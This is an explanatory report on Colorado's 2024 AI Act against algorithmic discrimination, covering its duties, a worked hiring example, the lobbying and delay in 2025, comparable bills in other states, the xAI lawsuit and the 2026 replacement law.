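# Tech Policy Press on the Colorado AI Act and state bills against algorithmic discrimination

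## Tech Policy Press and the Colorado law of 2024

The Colorado AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205 (the 2024 Act), was a state law against discrimination by automated systems. It targeted companies that build such systems or use them to help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or medical treatment. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024, and it was the first broad law of its kind in the United States. It never took effect. Lawmakers postponed its start date in 2025, and in May 2026 they repealed it and re-enacted it in amended form, as the law firm Wiley reported in *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* (2026). Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit outlet on technology and democracy, has published on the law since May 2024.

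Justin Hendrix and Bryan Jones founded Tech Policy Press. Hendrix is chief executive and editor, and previously spent more than a decade at The Economist and ran NYC Media Lab, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Justin Hendrix* page. Jones chairs the board. Tech Policy Press says its first money came mainly from the two founders and small donors. From 2022 it received grants from funders including the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, Reset.tech, the MacArthur Foundation and the Ford Foundation, and the search company DuckDuckGo made charitable donations in 2024 and 2025. The outlet says it makes editorial decisions independently of its donors. It also discloses that it occasionally publishes people whose organisations share its funders, which matters when a contributor works for an advocacy group.

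Tech Policy Press publishes several kinds of material, which carry different weight. News reports cover events. Analysis, often by lawyers or researchers, explains a bill or ruling. Contributed perspectives are signed opinion pieces by outsiders, and the outlet states in a standing notice that their views are not necessarily its own. The same caution applies to guests on its podcast, The Sunday Show. The outlet also keeps a policy tracker, which serves more as a record. The tracker's entry on the Colorado bill, *Colorado Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems*, follows the legislature's own summary almost word for word.

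Tech Policy Press published a guest article on the new law, *Colorado Makes History with the Nation's First Comprehensive AI Act*, on 24 May 2024, a week after the signing. Its author, Tatiana Rice, was a deputy director at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data policy. Rice was not a disinterested observer, because the forum had convened the multistate lawmakers' group that informed the bill. The forum's *Colorado Enacts First Comprehensive U.S. Law Governing Artificial Intelligence Systems* records this role. Rice (2024) argued that civil rights statutes from the 1960s already cover biased algorithms in theory, but that it is unclear how they apply to modern AI, and that the 2024 Act would fill this gap with testing, documentation and oversight. Rice conceded that the framework "may not be perfect" but stressed that many parties had welcomed it, including IBM, Microsoft, the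 Center for Democracy and Technology and Consumer Reports.

That list of supporters is accurate but makes support for the bill look somewhat stronger than it was. Consumer Reports had praised the bill but also listed its loopholes. The US Chamber of Commerce had objected to the bill outright, and the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association had asked for a veto, according to an article by Alex Siegal and Ivan Garcia for the National Association of Attorneys General. Rice also expected Colorado to have the first comprehensive AI law in force anywhere in the world, which did not happen.

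### What the 2024 Act required

The law's coverage depended on what a system helped to decide. A "consequential decision" was one with a material, legal or similarly significant effect on whether a person gets something, or at what cost and on what terms, in eight fields: education, employment, lending and other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. A "high-risk" AI system was any that made such a decision or was a "substantial factor" in making one. Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024), in *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, a section-by-section brief, point out that the law had no revenue or data threshold like those in state privacy laws. It could therefore apply to small firms as well as large ones.

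The definition excluded systems that perform a "narrow procedural task". It also excluded a long list of ordinary software, such as spreadsheets, calculators and spam filters, unless someone used it to make or substantially shape a consequential decision. According to MultiState's *Colorado Governor Receives Landmark AI Bill*, lawmakers cut provisions on general-purpose AI models and on the labelling of synthetic content shortly before passage. The bill still required any business offering an AI system meant to interact with consumers to tell them that it was AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonable person.

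The law addressed "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact, resulting from the use of an AI system, that disfavours people because of age, race, sex, disability, religion or another protected trait. Rice and colleagues read "impact" as including disparate impact, where a rule or tool is neutral on its face but disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. They also suggest that the word "unlawful" may have signalled that the sponsor meant to clarify existing civil rights law rather than expand it.

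The law put a duty of reasonable care on developers, which build or substantially modify a system, and deployers, which use it to make decisions. Both had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, but the law did not ban the discrimination itself. Rice and colleagues expected enforcers to apply something like a proportionality test, asking what a careful company would have done in the circumstances, so a biased result would not by itself have proved a violation.

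Most of the text set out what care required in practice. A developer had to give its customers a statement of the system's foreseeable uses and known harmful uses, a summary of the training data, an account of how it had tested for bias and addressed it, and whatever else they needed to complete an impact assessment. It also had to publish a short statement about its high-risk systems. If the developer discovered that a system had caused discrimination or was reasonably likely to have done so, or received a credible report of this from a deployer, it had 90 days to disclose the risk to the attorney general and all known deployers.

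The deployer's list was longer:

- a risk-management policy and programme, reasonable in light of the company's size and of the AI risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards body;
- an impact assessment every year, and again within 90 days of a substantial modification, covering the system's purpose, data, performance measures, discrimination risks and monitoring;
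- a yearly review to check that the system was not causing discrimination;
- a public statement about the high-risk systems in use;
- notice to each person, no later than the moment of decision, that a high-risk system was involved;
- after an adverse decision, the principal reasons for it, a chance to correct wrong personal data and a chance to appeal, with human review where that was technically feasible and in the person's interest;
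- a report to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that the system had caused discrimination.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legislature's summary, describes a rebuttable presumption under which a developer or deployer that complied with the listed provisions counted as having used reasonable care unless the state could show otherwise. A company also had a separate defence if it found and fixed a violation itself while following a recognised risk-management framework, but it had to prove that it had done so.

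The law had many exemptions. A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees that did not train the system on its own data could skip the risk programme, the impact assessment and the public statement, but still had to provide notices and appeals. Insurers subject to Colorado's existing rules on algorithms counted as compliant, as did banks whose regulators applied rules at least as strict. The law also exempted systems approved by a federal agency, such as the Food and Drug Administration, and allowed companies to withhold trade secrets.

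Only the attorney general could enforce the 2024 Act, which gave individuals no right to sue. Each violation was a deceptive trade practice under the state's consumer protection law, with a penalty of up to $20,000, according to the National Association of Attorneys General article.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, an employer with 400 staff buys a résumé-ranking tool from a vendor and interviews only the applicants the tool passes. A thousand people apply, 500 from each of two groups. The tool passes 100 from the first group and 60 from the second.

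The tool would almost certainly have been high-risk. Under the session law (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), any AI recommendation about a person was a substantial factor if it was "used as a basis" for a consequential decision, and a ranking that settles who gets an interview fits that description. The vendor, as developer, would have had to give the employer documentation on the tool's training data, limits and bias testing beforehand. If the employer had then sent the vendor a credible report of discrimination, the vendor would have had 90 days to alert the attorney general and every other known customer using the tool.

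The employer, as deployer, would have needed a risk programme and a yearly impact assessment for the tool. It would have had to notify all 1,000 applicants. It would also have had to give the 840 applicants whom the tool rejected the reasons, including how far the tool contributed and what data it drew on, and a chance to correct errors and appeal. If the employer had had 40 staff instead of 400 and had not trained the tool on its own data, it could have dropped the programme and the assessment, but the 840 rejected applicants would have kept their rights.

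It is harder to say whether the gap amounts to discrimination. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal employment guidelines, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). The lower pass rate here, 12%, is three-fifths of the higher one, 20%. To reach four-fifths, the tool would have had to pass 80 applicants from the lower group, and it passed 60. Chance is a poor explanation for the gap. If the tool were equally likely to pass members of either group, a gap this wide would occur less than once in a thousand rounds of hiring. But failing the four-fifths test does not settle the question, because an employer can answer that the tool measures something the job requires and that the business needs it. The rule also covers only race, sex and ethnic group, so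 it would not apply if the two groups were older and younger applicants, although Colorado's definition covered age.

The 2024 Act set no numerical threshold, such as four-fifths. Rice and colleagues contrast it with New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring tools, which mandates specific auditing practices and which critics say relies on undeveloped standards or the wrong metrics. Colorado let deployers choose their own test, provided they ran and documented it. Civil society groups complained that this gave companies too much room to declare themselves fair. In the example, the employer could have picked a measure on which the tool looked better than 0.6, and the attorney general would have had to argue that a careful company would not have chosen it.

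The federal benchmark has become less certain since then. In May 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, issued *Title VII and AI* (2023), its guidance on assessing adverse impact in AI hiring tools. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the EEOC that its guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. It objected that they pressured employers into racial discrimination by exposing them to liability for unequal outcomes regardless of likely intent. By October the EEOC had sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Liability for disparate impact does not depend on the guidelines and would outlast them, as the Daily Report's *Beyond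 the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) argues. But a state law that forbids only "unlawful" impact relies on other law to determine which impacts are unlawful, and part of that other law is now in dispute.

### A governor who wanted less and advocates who wanted more

Governor Polis had doubts about disparate impact two years before the Justice Department acted. The bill had passed the Senate 28 to 7 and the House 41 to 22, despite requests, including from his own administration, to set up a task force instead. Polis, a former dot-com entrepreneur, signed it "with reservations". The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* quotes his warning in the signing letter of a "complex compliance regime" and of a patchwork of state rules that would deter competition. He hoped that Congress would set one national standard. Failing that, he wanted the legislature to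 amend the law before it took effect, particularly to refocus it on intentional discrimination.

That last request concerned a central part of the law. In the résumé example, neither the vendor that trained the ranking model nor the employer that bought it meant to disadvantage the second group, but the gap appeared anyway. Under a rule based mainly on intent, the ratio of 0.6 would be weak evidence by itself, and there would be much less reason to test such a tool. According to the National Association of Attorneys General article, the Center for Democracy and Technology replied to critics that liability for discriminatory impact is a "central tenet of our civil rights laws" and that Colorado was not necessarily creating a new or higher standard. The industry groups had a fair practical point that a skewed outcome may originate in the training data, where neither company can easily find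 it.

Others thought the law was too weak. The attorney general's office, which would have had to enforce it, testified that the bill had too few guardrails. Consumer Reports welcomed the signing but asked for changes in the same statement. The law did not define a "narrow procedural task", so a company might claim that screening out résumés was one, which would exempt the tool in the example from the law entirely. Consumer Reports also thought the trade-secret protection was broad enough to hide evidence of discrimination, and it wanted stronger enforcement.

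In December 2024 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and 12 other organisations went further in an open letter, announced in EPIC's *Advocacy groups call on Colorado lawmakers to strengthen the state’s AI Act* (2024). They asked lawmakers to replace the duty of care with an outright prohibition on algorithmic discrimination and to give individuals the right to sue. Under a prohibition, the employer in the example could not have defended an unlawful gap by producing its paperwork.

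The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, made the fullest case for private lawsuits, writing after the 2025 delay. EFF argued that no agency has the staff to pursue every violation and that industries sometimes capture their regulators. It said people in Illinois and Texas have similar legal rights to biometric privacy, but those in Illinois enjoy them far more in practice because they can sue. EFF also wanted to delete the rebuttable presumption, which it said might make it harder for a rejected applicant to prove discrimination. This second argument is less certain, because the presumption concerned the duty of care in the 2024 Act, which only the attorney general could enforce, and a rejected applicant would have had to sue under older civil rights law. Rice and colleagues had written that only an amendment, a rule from the attorney general or a court could settle whether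 a company could use its compliance with the 2024 Act as a defense in such a suit.

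## Similar bills in other states and the delay of August 2025

Colorado modelled its 2024 Act on a bill by James Maroney, a Democratic state senator, that failed in Connecticut (Pluribus News, *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*). In 2023 Maroney announced plans for a working group of state lawmakers on AI, and more than 60 legislators began meeting that September. By October 2024 the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group had over 200 members from more than 45 states, according to its convenor, the Future of Privacy Forum (2024). Maroney chaired a bipartisan steering committee that included Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the 2024 Act; Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas Republican; and Michelle Maldonado, a Virginia Democrat.

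Technology companies had told legislators that they disliked a patchwork of state laws, so the group's members wanted common definitions that each state could adapt. Lawmakers from 32 states signed an open letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, promising draft model bills by January 2025 but adding that no member was endorsing another's draft.

The first draft of Capriglione's bill, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, used Colorado's definition of algorithmic discrimination, "unlawful differential treatment or impact". In February 2025, MultiState's *Virginia Moves Legislative Framework for High-Risk AI Systems* (2025) counted 17 bills in 10 states that followed the Colorado and Connecticut pattern.

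By then the forum was under attack from the right. In January Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, challenged the forum's chief executive on social media over its part in the bills. On 25 February the forum withdrew from the group, saying misperceptions about it could damage the forum's nonpartisan standing. The forum denied any role in the Texas bill and said Capriglione had worked with a conservative group, the Texas Public Policy Foundation. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, the committee's chairman, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, nevertheless called the forum a "key player" in creating that bill. The shared definition suggests that Capriglione's draft borrowed from Colorado's law or a common source, but it does not show that the forum wrote any of it.

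### Connecticut, Virginia and Texas

Maroney's bill, SB 2, passed the Connecticut Senate in 2024 and again in 2025. Both times it died in the House because Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, threatened a veto. In 2024 Lamont objected mostly to Connecticut going first. Fortune (2024) reported him saying that the states should act "as a collective" and that "you shouldn't have one state doing it". The working group was an attempt at such collective action, but some state still had to pass the first law.

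In 2025 senators tried to meet the governor's objections. They removed the duty of care, the impact assessments and every obligation on developers, according to MultiState's *Connecticut's AI Bill Sheds Major Mandates* (2025). The bill would still have required companies using AI for consequential decisions to notify people, explain adverse decisions and offer an appeal with human review. Lamont's chief innovation officer still objected, arguing that a state with 1% of the US population should not be among the first to regulate, and the House speaker never called a vote, as CT Mirror (2025) reported. Connecticut did enact some of the individual rights in Maroney's programme that year through a privacy law, SB 1295, but without the duties to prevent discrimination. The law lets people opt out of having automated systems use their personal data for significant decisions about jobs, housing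 or insurance, and lets them question the results.

Virginia's HB 2094, which Maldonado sponsored, got further. The House first passed it 51 to 47 and the Senate 21 to 19, and it would have been the second broad state law of its kind. It followed the structure of Colorado's law but was weaker. *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed, What's Next* (2025), an analysis by Laura Caroli for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts the fines for intentional violations at $1,000 to $10,000, compared with a maximum of $20,000 in Colorado. Unlike Colorado's law, the bill also excluded systems that perform "a preparatory task" to a consequential decision. The vendor of the résumé-ranking tool in the earlier example could have argued that ranking only prepares for a human's hiring decision.

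Two opposing camps asked for the bill's defeat within four days of each other. EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America wrote to Virginia's senators on 16 February, in a letter headed "oppose unless amended". EPIC (2025) repeated the demands it had made in Colorado for an outright ban and a right to sue, and asked senators to remove the rebuttable presumption. It also objected that the definition of "consumer" left out people acting in an employment context. This was a serious gap because employment was one of the fields the bill was meant to cover.

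The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) wrote to Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, on 19 February, arguing that lawmakers should rely on existing law first, that nobody had checked how the bill fitted with the Virginia Human Rights Act, and that small businesses would get no explicit relief. In the Cardinal News opinion article *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (2025), the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, estimated that compliance would cost $290 million.

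Youngkin vetoed the bill on 24 March. His veto message, the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Governor's Veto* (2025), closely followed the industry's argument. It cited existing laws on discrimination and privacy and an "especially onerous burden" on smaller firms, but gave no cost figure. EPIC was also "pleased to see it vetoed", according to its *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025), which called for stronger legislation the following year. Businesses were not entirely united. Verizon testified for the bill, according to Miller's *High-risk AI bill passes in Virginia; consumer groups worry about loopholes* (2025). Workday, a human-resources software company facing a lawsuit over alleged discrimination by its hiring tool, had endorsed the working group's efforts, according to the R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for ‘hiding’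 work*.

In Texas, the sponsor himself scaled back the bill. Capriglione had wanted "a red state model" that other states could copy, and HB 1709 as filed still contained a duty of care and annual impact assessments, according to MultiState's *Scaled Back AI Governance Bill Sent to Texas Governor* (2025). In March 2025 he replaced it with HB 149, which had the same name. Pluribus News reported that the new bill prohibited developing AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class". Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 22 June.

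The employment lawyers Ackie, Flores and colleagues (2025) write in *Texas Joins the Fray and Enacts AI Legislation* that the final Texas law expressly rules out disparate impact as a theory of discrimination and puts most of its compliance burden on government bodies. In the résumé example, the gap between the two groups' pass rates would violate the law only if someone could show that the developer or employer meant to discriminate. Governor Polis had wanted a similar shift towards intent in Colorado.

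### Why bipartisan support faded

Cristiano Lima-Strong, an associate editor at Tech Policy Press, discussed these setbacks on the outlet's podcast with Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, and Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation. In the episode, *How US States Are Shaping AI Policy Amid Federal Debate*, published on 13 July (Lima-Strong, 2025), Brennen described a "partisan sorting" of AI bills. He said bills against algorithmic discrimination had once attracted sponsors from both parties, but Republican states were now turning to government use of AI, study commissions and deepfakes, while interest in consumer protection remained mainly in Democratic states.

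Brennen suspected that the word "discrimination" set off worries about "woke ideology on the right", and Tsukayama wondered the same. Cruz's attack on the forum is some evidence for this, since the senator's office wrote of "so-called" algorithmic discrimination and tied the bills to diversity programmes. But Youngkin's veto message was about cost and growth. Party differences also cannot explain Connecticut, where a Democratic governor stopped a Democratic senator's bill, or Colorado, where a Democratic governor was trying to narrow a law that a Democrat had sponsored.

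Brennen also linked the forum's break with the working group to Cruz's criticism, but the Senate Commerce Committee (2025) dated Cruz's letter 7 April, six weeks after the forum had left. Earlier critics such as Thierer are a more likely cause. The group carried on, and member Monique Priestley of Vermont said it would discuss a more formal structure, according to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025).

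Tsukayama said another reason for the slowdown was that legislators elsewhere were waiting to see whether Colorado would keep its law. They were also watching Congress.

### The attempt at a federal moratorium

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. It was unclear which laws the bill would affect. *The State AI Laws Likeliest To Be Blocked by a Moratorium* (Lima-Strong, 2025), an analysis published on 6 June, presented ratings by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had shared its report with Tech Policy Press in advance. The article disclosed that the group opposed the moratorium and named some of its funders, including the Omidyar Network, which has also funded Tech Policy Press.

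The group rated the 2024 Act among the laws "likely" to be blocked, because it regulated AI by creating civil liability for developers. It gave the same rating to two Illinois laws on AI in hiring and to disclosure rules in Utah and California. It rated an effect on privacy, children's online safety and deepfake laws as "possible", since the moratorium's wording might cover many kinds of algorithms. It considered rules for state agencies' own use of AI "unlikely" to be blocked, because the House text covered only AI that had entered interstate commerce. On this reading, the moratorium would have pushed states towards Texas's approach of regulating their own agencies and leaving private employers and lenders alone.

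The proposal influenced how states planned to enforce their laws even before Congress decided on it. In his signing statement for the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), Abbott told agencies to protect the state's federal funding if federal law prohibited state enforcement. Funding was a concern because the Senate's version of the proposal made federal broadband money conditional on a pause in enforcement.

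The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, but some of the 99 still wanted a moratorium in some form. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that Cruz, the moratorium's chief sponsor, had negotiated a shorter version with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, and urged colleagues to remove the provision when she abandoned the deal. Blackburn said she was concerned about "kids, creators, and conservatives", and Brennen thought that a Tennessee law protecting artists' voices and likenesses was probably one of the main reasons the moratorium failed. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* notes that 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also opposed it. But a governor could want to keep deepfake laws without supporting Colorado's approach to hiring software. Polis, whose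 own state had the most to lose, supported the moratorium because he hoped for a single national policy.

### The special session of August 2025

Colorado now had to decide for itself whether to amend or postpone the 2024 Act, after efforts to do so had failed in the regular session that spring. On 6 August Polis called legislators back for a special session starting 21 August, mainly to close a $750 million budget gap, and put the AI law on the agenda. MultiState's *Lawmakers to Decide the Future of Colorado’s AI Law* (2025) compares the four bills that legislators introduced.

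| Bill | Backers | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| HB 1009 | Republican sponsor | Delay the law to August 2027 and limit it to employment and public safety |
| SB 8 | Republican sponsor | Repeal the law and state that existing anti-discrimination law covers decisions made by AI |
| HB 1008 | Democratic sponsors, some Republican support | Repeal most duties, require companies to disclose when a consumer is dealing with AI, and apply existing consumer and civil rights law |
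| SB 4 | Rodriguez and Representative Brianna Titone, Democrats | Replace the duty of care with disclosure duties, cover more systems, and make developers and deployers share liability |

With Democrats in control of both chambers, only HB 1008 and SB 4 had a real chance of passing. Industry favoured HB 1008, while consumer and labour groups backed SB 4 even though it would have dropped the risk programmes and impact assessments at the centre of the 2024 Act. SB 4 would instead have given people more access to the data behind a decision, removed the small-business exemption and placed more responsibility on developers.

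That last change caused the trouble. SB 4 made developers and deployers "jointly and severally" liable, which generally means a claimant can recover the full amount from either company and leave the two to divide the cost. The vendor of the résumé tool was liable under the 2024 Act only for its own lack of care. SB 4 could have made it pay for discrimination that occurred when an employer used its product, unless the employer had misused the tool in a way the vendor had forbidden and could not have foreseen.

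Titone argued that developers "have the ultimate responsibility for what their AI does". Caroli's analysis of the Virginia bill supports part of this, since deployers are often schools or small firms with little technical expertise. When the European Union wrote its own AI law, large technology companies pressed for deployers to bear more of the burden, arguing that deployers know the setting in which a system operates. That argument served the companies' interests, but it has some merit. The vendor of a hiring tool does not decide which jobs an employer uses it for, or whether anyone checks its rankings. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce warned that shared liability would bring "higher legal risks for all businesses", according to Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law*.

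By Sunday 24 August leading Democrats thought they had the outline of a deal. Rodriguez had given up a requirement that deployers list the 20 personal characteristics that had most influenced an adverse decision. But Rodriguez also removed the exceptions that protected companies from shared liability, Simon reports in *Colorado's AI Act* (Business Law Today). By Monday morning the deal was falling apart. Rodriguez withdrew the liability amendment, too late to save the deal, then replaced the rest of the bill's substance with a provision moving the 2024 Act's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

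Titone withdrew as a sponsor in protest. The delay passed the House 48 to 14 and the Senate 29 to 3. All but two of the votes against it came from Democrats, some of whom said the legislature was letting the technology lobby bully it, The Colorado Sun (2025) reported. Polis signed the bill on 28 August.

### Whether the tech lobby won

The next day Tech Policy Press published a guest article, *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power*, by Serena Oduro, policy manager at the research institute Data & Society. Oduro (2025) argued that industry had used warnings about "stifling innovation" to weaken an essential protection, as it had done against earlier bills in California and Congress. Oduro also saw Polis's support for the moratorium as a sign that a Democratic governor was willing to side with the Trump administration on deregulation, and warned that the delay gave the industry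 another legislative session in which to get the law diluted or repealed.

The sponsors' accounts largely support this. Rodriguez said that business, consumer advocates, labour and educators had come together but that "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability". Titone told Governing's *Inside the Controversy Over Colorado’s AI Law* (2025) that smaller Colorado technology firms had been open to accepting some liability, while the largest companies called it a nonstarter. Titone thought those companies felt little pressure to compromise because they had the president's support. Simon cites an Axios Denver count of roughly 150 lobbyists working on Rodriguez's bill for more than 100 companies and organisations, though these included health care companies as well as technology firms.

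But the sponsors were not neutral, and Rodriguez overstated how united business was. The state's main business group also opposed shared liability. Its president, Loren Furman, said a few days were too short to settle a complex legal question and had proposed moderated talks instead. Some consumer and labour groups found that too weak. Rodriguez had said beforehand that the special session was the wrong place for the issue. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said the proposed deal "fell short" and called the delay a "constructive step" towards clearer rules for high-risk AI. That statement is consistent with Oduro's view that the industry was trying to delay the law, but also with a real disagreement over a liability clause that had changed during the final weekend. Some people outside industry wanted changes too, and the law's critics included the state's Democratic attorney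 general, Phil Weiser, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025).

Miller (2025) reported in *Revamped Colorado AI Act advances in special legislative session* that SB 4 would have covered more systems and exposed developers to more liability, but would also have rolled back requirements meant to prevent discrimination. Oduro's description of the bill as an "expansion of consumer protections" is therefore only partly right. The duties that SB 4 would have removed remained law when the bill failed.

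The cost to the state is a weaker explanation for the delay. The state budget director estimated that the law would cost Colorado $2.5 million to $5 million a year, and Polis said up to $6 million, according to Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect*. Even $6 million was less than 1% of the budget gap that legislators had met to close.

Simon rejected the idea that industry had won, concluding that the law had proved "remarkably difficult to undo". Four bills and heavy lobbying had failed to narrow the law, add an exemption or weaken a single duty. The sponsors had already offered a delay of about three months, so industry gained only about two more.

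This is a good argument against headlines saying the law had been gutted, but it understates the importance of the new date. If the law had taken effect on 1 February, legislators returning in January would have had only weeks to change it first. Moving the start to 30 June gave them the whole 120-day session. The large technology companies could not get HB 1008 passed in August, but they avoided shared liability and gained time to try again. Simon expected the approaching deadline to make wholesale changes "practically impossible", but legislators replaced the law the following May, seven weeks before it was due to take effect.

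## How Colorado replaced its law in 2026

Governor Polis began another attempt to rewrite the 2024 Act about two months before President Trump singled it out. By mid-October 2025 Polis had convened the Colorado AI Policy Work Group, where industry representatives, consumer advocates, hospitals, school districts and technology companies tried to agree on a replacement before the new start date of 30 June. *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, recounts the negotiations.

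In December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set out how the federal government would discourage, challenge and perhaps preempt state AI laws, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. The order said the 2024 Act forced models to "produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups, as Cooper, Weaver and colleagues report in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to publish a list of onerous ones by 11 March 2026. Commerce had not done so by late April. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the threat depended mainly on lawsuits.

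The Colorado AI Policy Work Group's draft bill, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), is dated March and defined automated decision-making technology in nearly the words that later became law. The first lawsuit came in April, after the draft, so it cannot have prompted the new design, although it gave legislators another reason to hurry. The executive order may have influenced the negotiators.

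### The xAI lawsuit

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued Attorney General Phil Weiser in federal court on 9 April. It claimed that the 2024 Act violated the First Amendment, burdened interstate commerce, was unconstitutionally vague and denied equal protection.

Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) summarises the First Amendment claim as being that the rules on algorithmic discrimination would compel developers to re-engineer their models' outputs to suit viewpoints the state preferred. The claim works only if a model's output counts as protected speech and a duty to guard against unequal outcomes amounts to an order to change that speech. That is easier to argue for a chatbot such as xAI's Grok than for the résumé-ranking tool in the earlier example, because the tool produces a list for an employer to act on and Colorado was concerned with who got an interview.

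On 24 April the Justice Department moved to join the case, its first intervention against state AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued on equal protection grounds that the 2024 Act compels discrimination, because a company that must prevent unintended disparate impact will have to take race or sex into account when it adjusts its model. It also argued that the Act authorises discrimination by making an exception for systems used solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

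The law did not prohibit algorithmic discrimination, so EPIC and other advocates had wanted a prohibition added. The Justice Department (2026) also told the public, incorrectly, that the law "prohibits" such discrimination.

Colorado had filed no response when the Miami Herald reported on the case in late April, and Weiser's spokesman declined to comment. The court then suspended the deadlines, so the state did not have to defend the law on the merits. It could reasonably have argued from the text that the law covered a system only when the system made or substantially shaped a decision about a person, and that the law required care and testing, not any particular output. The duties to publish statements and provide documentation are harder to defend because they compel companies to speak. But a district court in California had refused to block that state's law on the disclosure of training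 data, which xAI had also challenged. That case was on appeal in April.

The department's first argument applies to only some ways of fixing a skewed tool. The vendor in the résumé example could close the gap between the two groups by giving extra points to members of the lower-scoring group, which would be the discrimination the department described. Or it could remove an input, such as an unexplained gap in employment, that lowered that group's scores without predicting performance. Removing the input treats every applicant alike, and the 2024 Act did not require adding points. The department's argument would also threaten disparate-impact law well beyond AI, since an employer using a paper test faces the same choice.

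The exception for diversity was more vulnerable to legal challenge. Colorado could have argued that inviting more people to apply is different from choosing among them, and that an exception to a state definition does not excuse anyone from federal civil rights law. No court has decided either point.

### What the court ordered

On 27 April, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted a joint request to pause the case. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars the attorney general from starting any enforcement, including an investigation, over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction, which xAI has yet to request. This applies to the 2024 Act and any law enacted in the 2026 session that replaces or amends it, including the 2026 Act. The order contains no finding on whether the 2024 Act is constitutional.

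Cooper and colleagues describe the agreement as a promise not to enforce the law against xAI. The order's wording is broader because it does not specify who committed the violation. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* likewise reports a general protection from penalties and investigation. As written, the order would protect an employer that broke the 2026 Act on 2 January 2027 if the court ruled in February.

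The order binds only the attorney general, however, and does not postpone the Act. A rejected applicant can still sue for discrimination under older law.

xAI must file its motion within 28 days of the final adoption of the rules implementing the law. In October Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was still suspended.

### What the 2026 Act removed and kept

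Legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May. It passed the Senate on 7 May and the House on 9 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Polis signed it on 14 May. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* described support for the bill as broad and bipartisan. Rodriguez sponsored it, and Titone, who had withdrawn from the August bill in protest, also backed it.

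The table compares the main duties, using the signed text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that is a substantial factor in a consequential decision | Any technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" such a decision |
| Fields | Eight | Seven; legal services dropped |
| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | None |
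| Risk programme, impact assessment, yearly review | Most deployers | None; companies keep compliance records for three years |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Developer's documentation | Uses, data, limits, bias testing and mitigation | Uses, categories of training data, known limits and risks, instructions |
| Notice before a decision | To each person | A prominent public notice is enough |
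| After an adverse decision | Principal reasons, correction, appeal with human review where technically feasible | Description of the tool's role within 30 days; correction and human review on request, the latter where "commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the violation |

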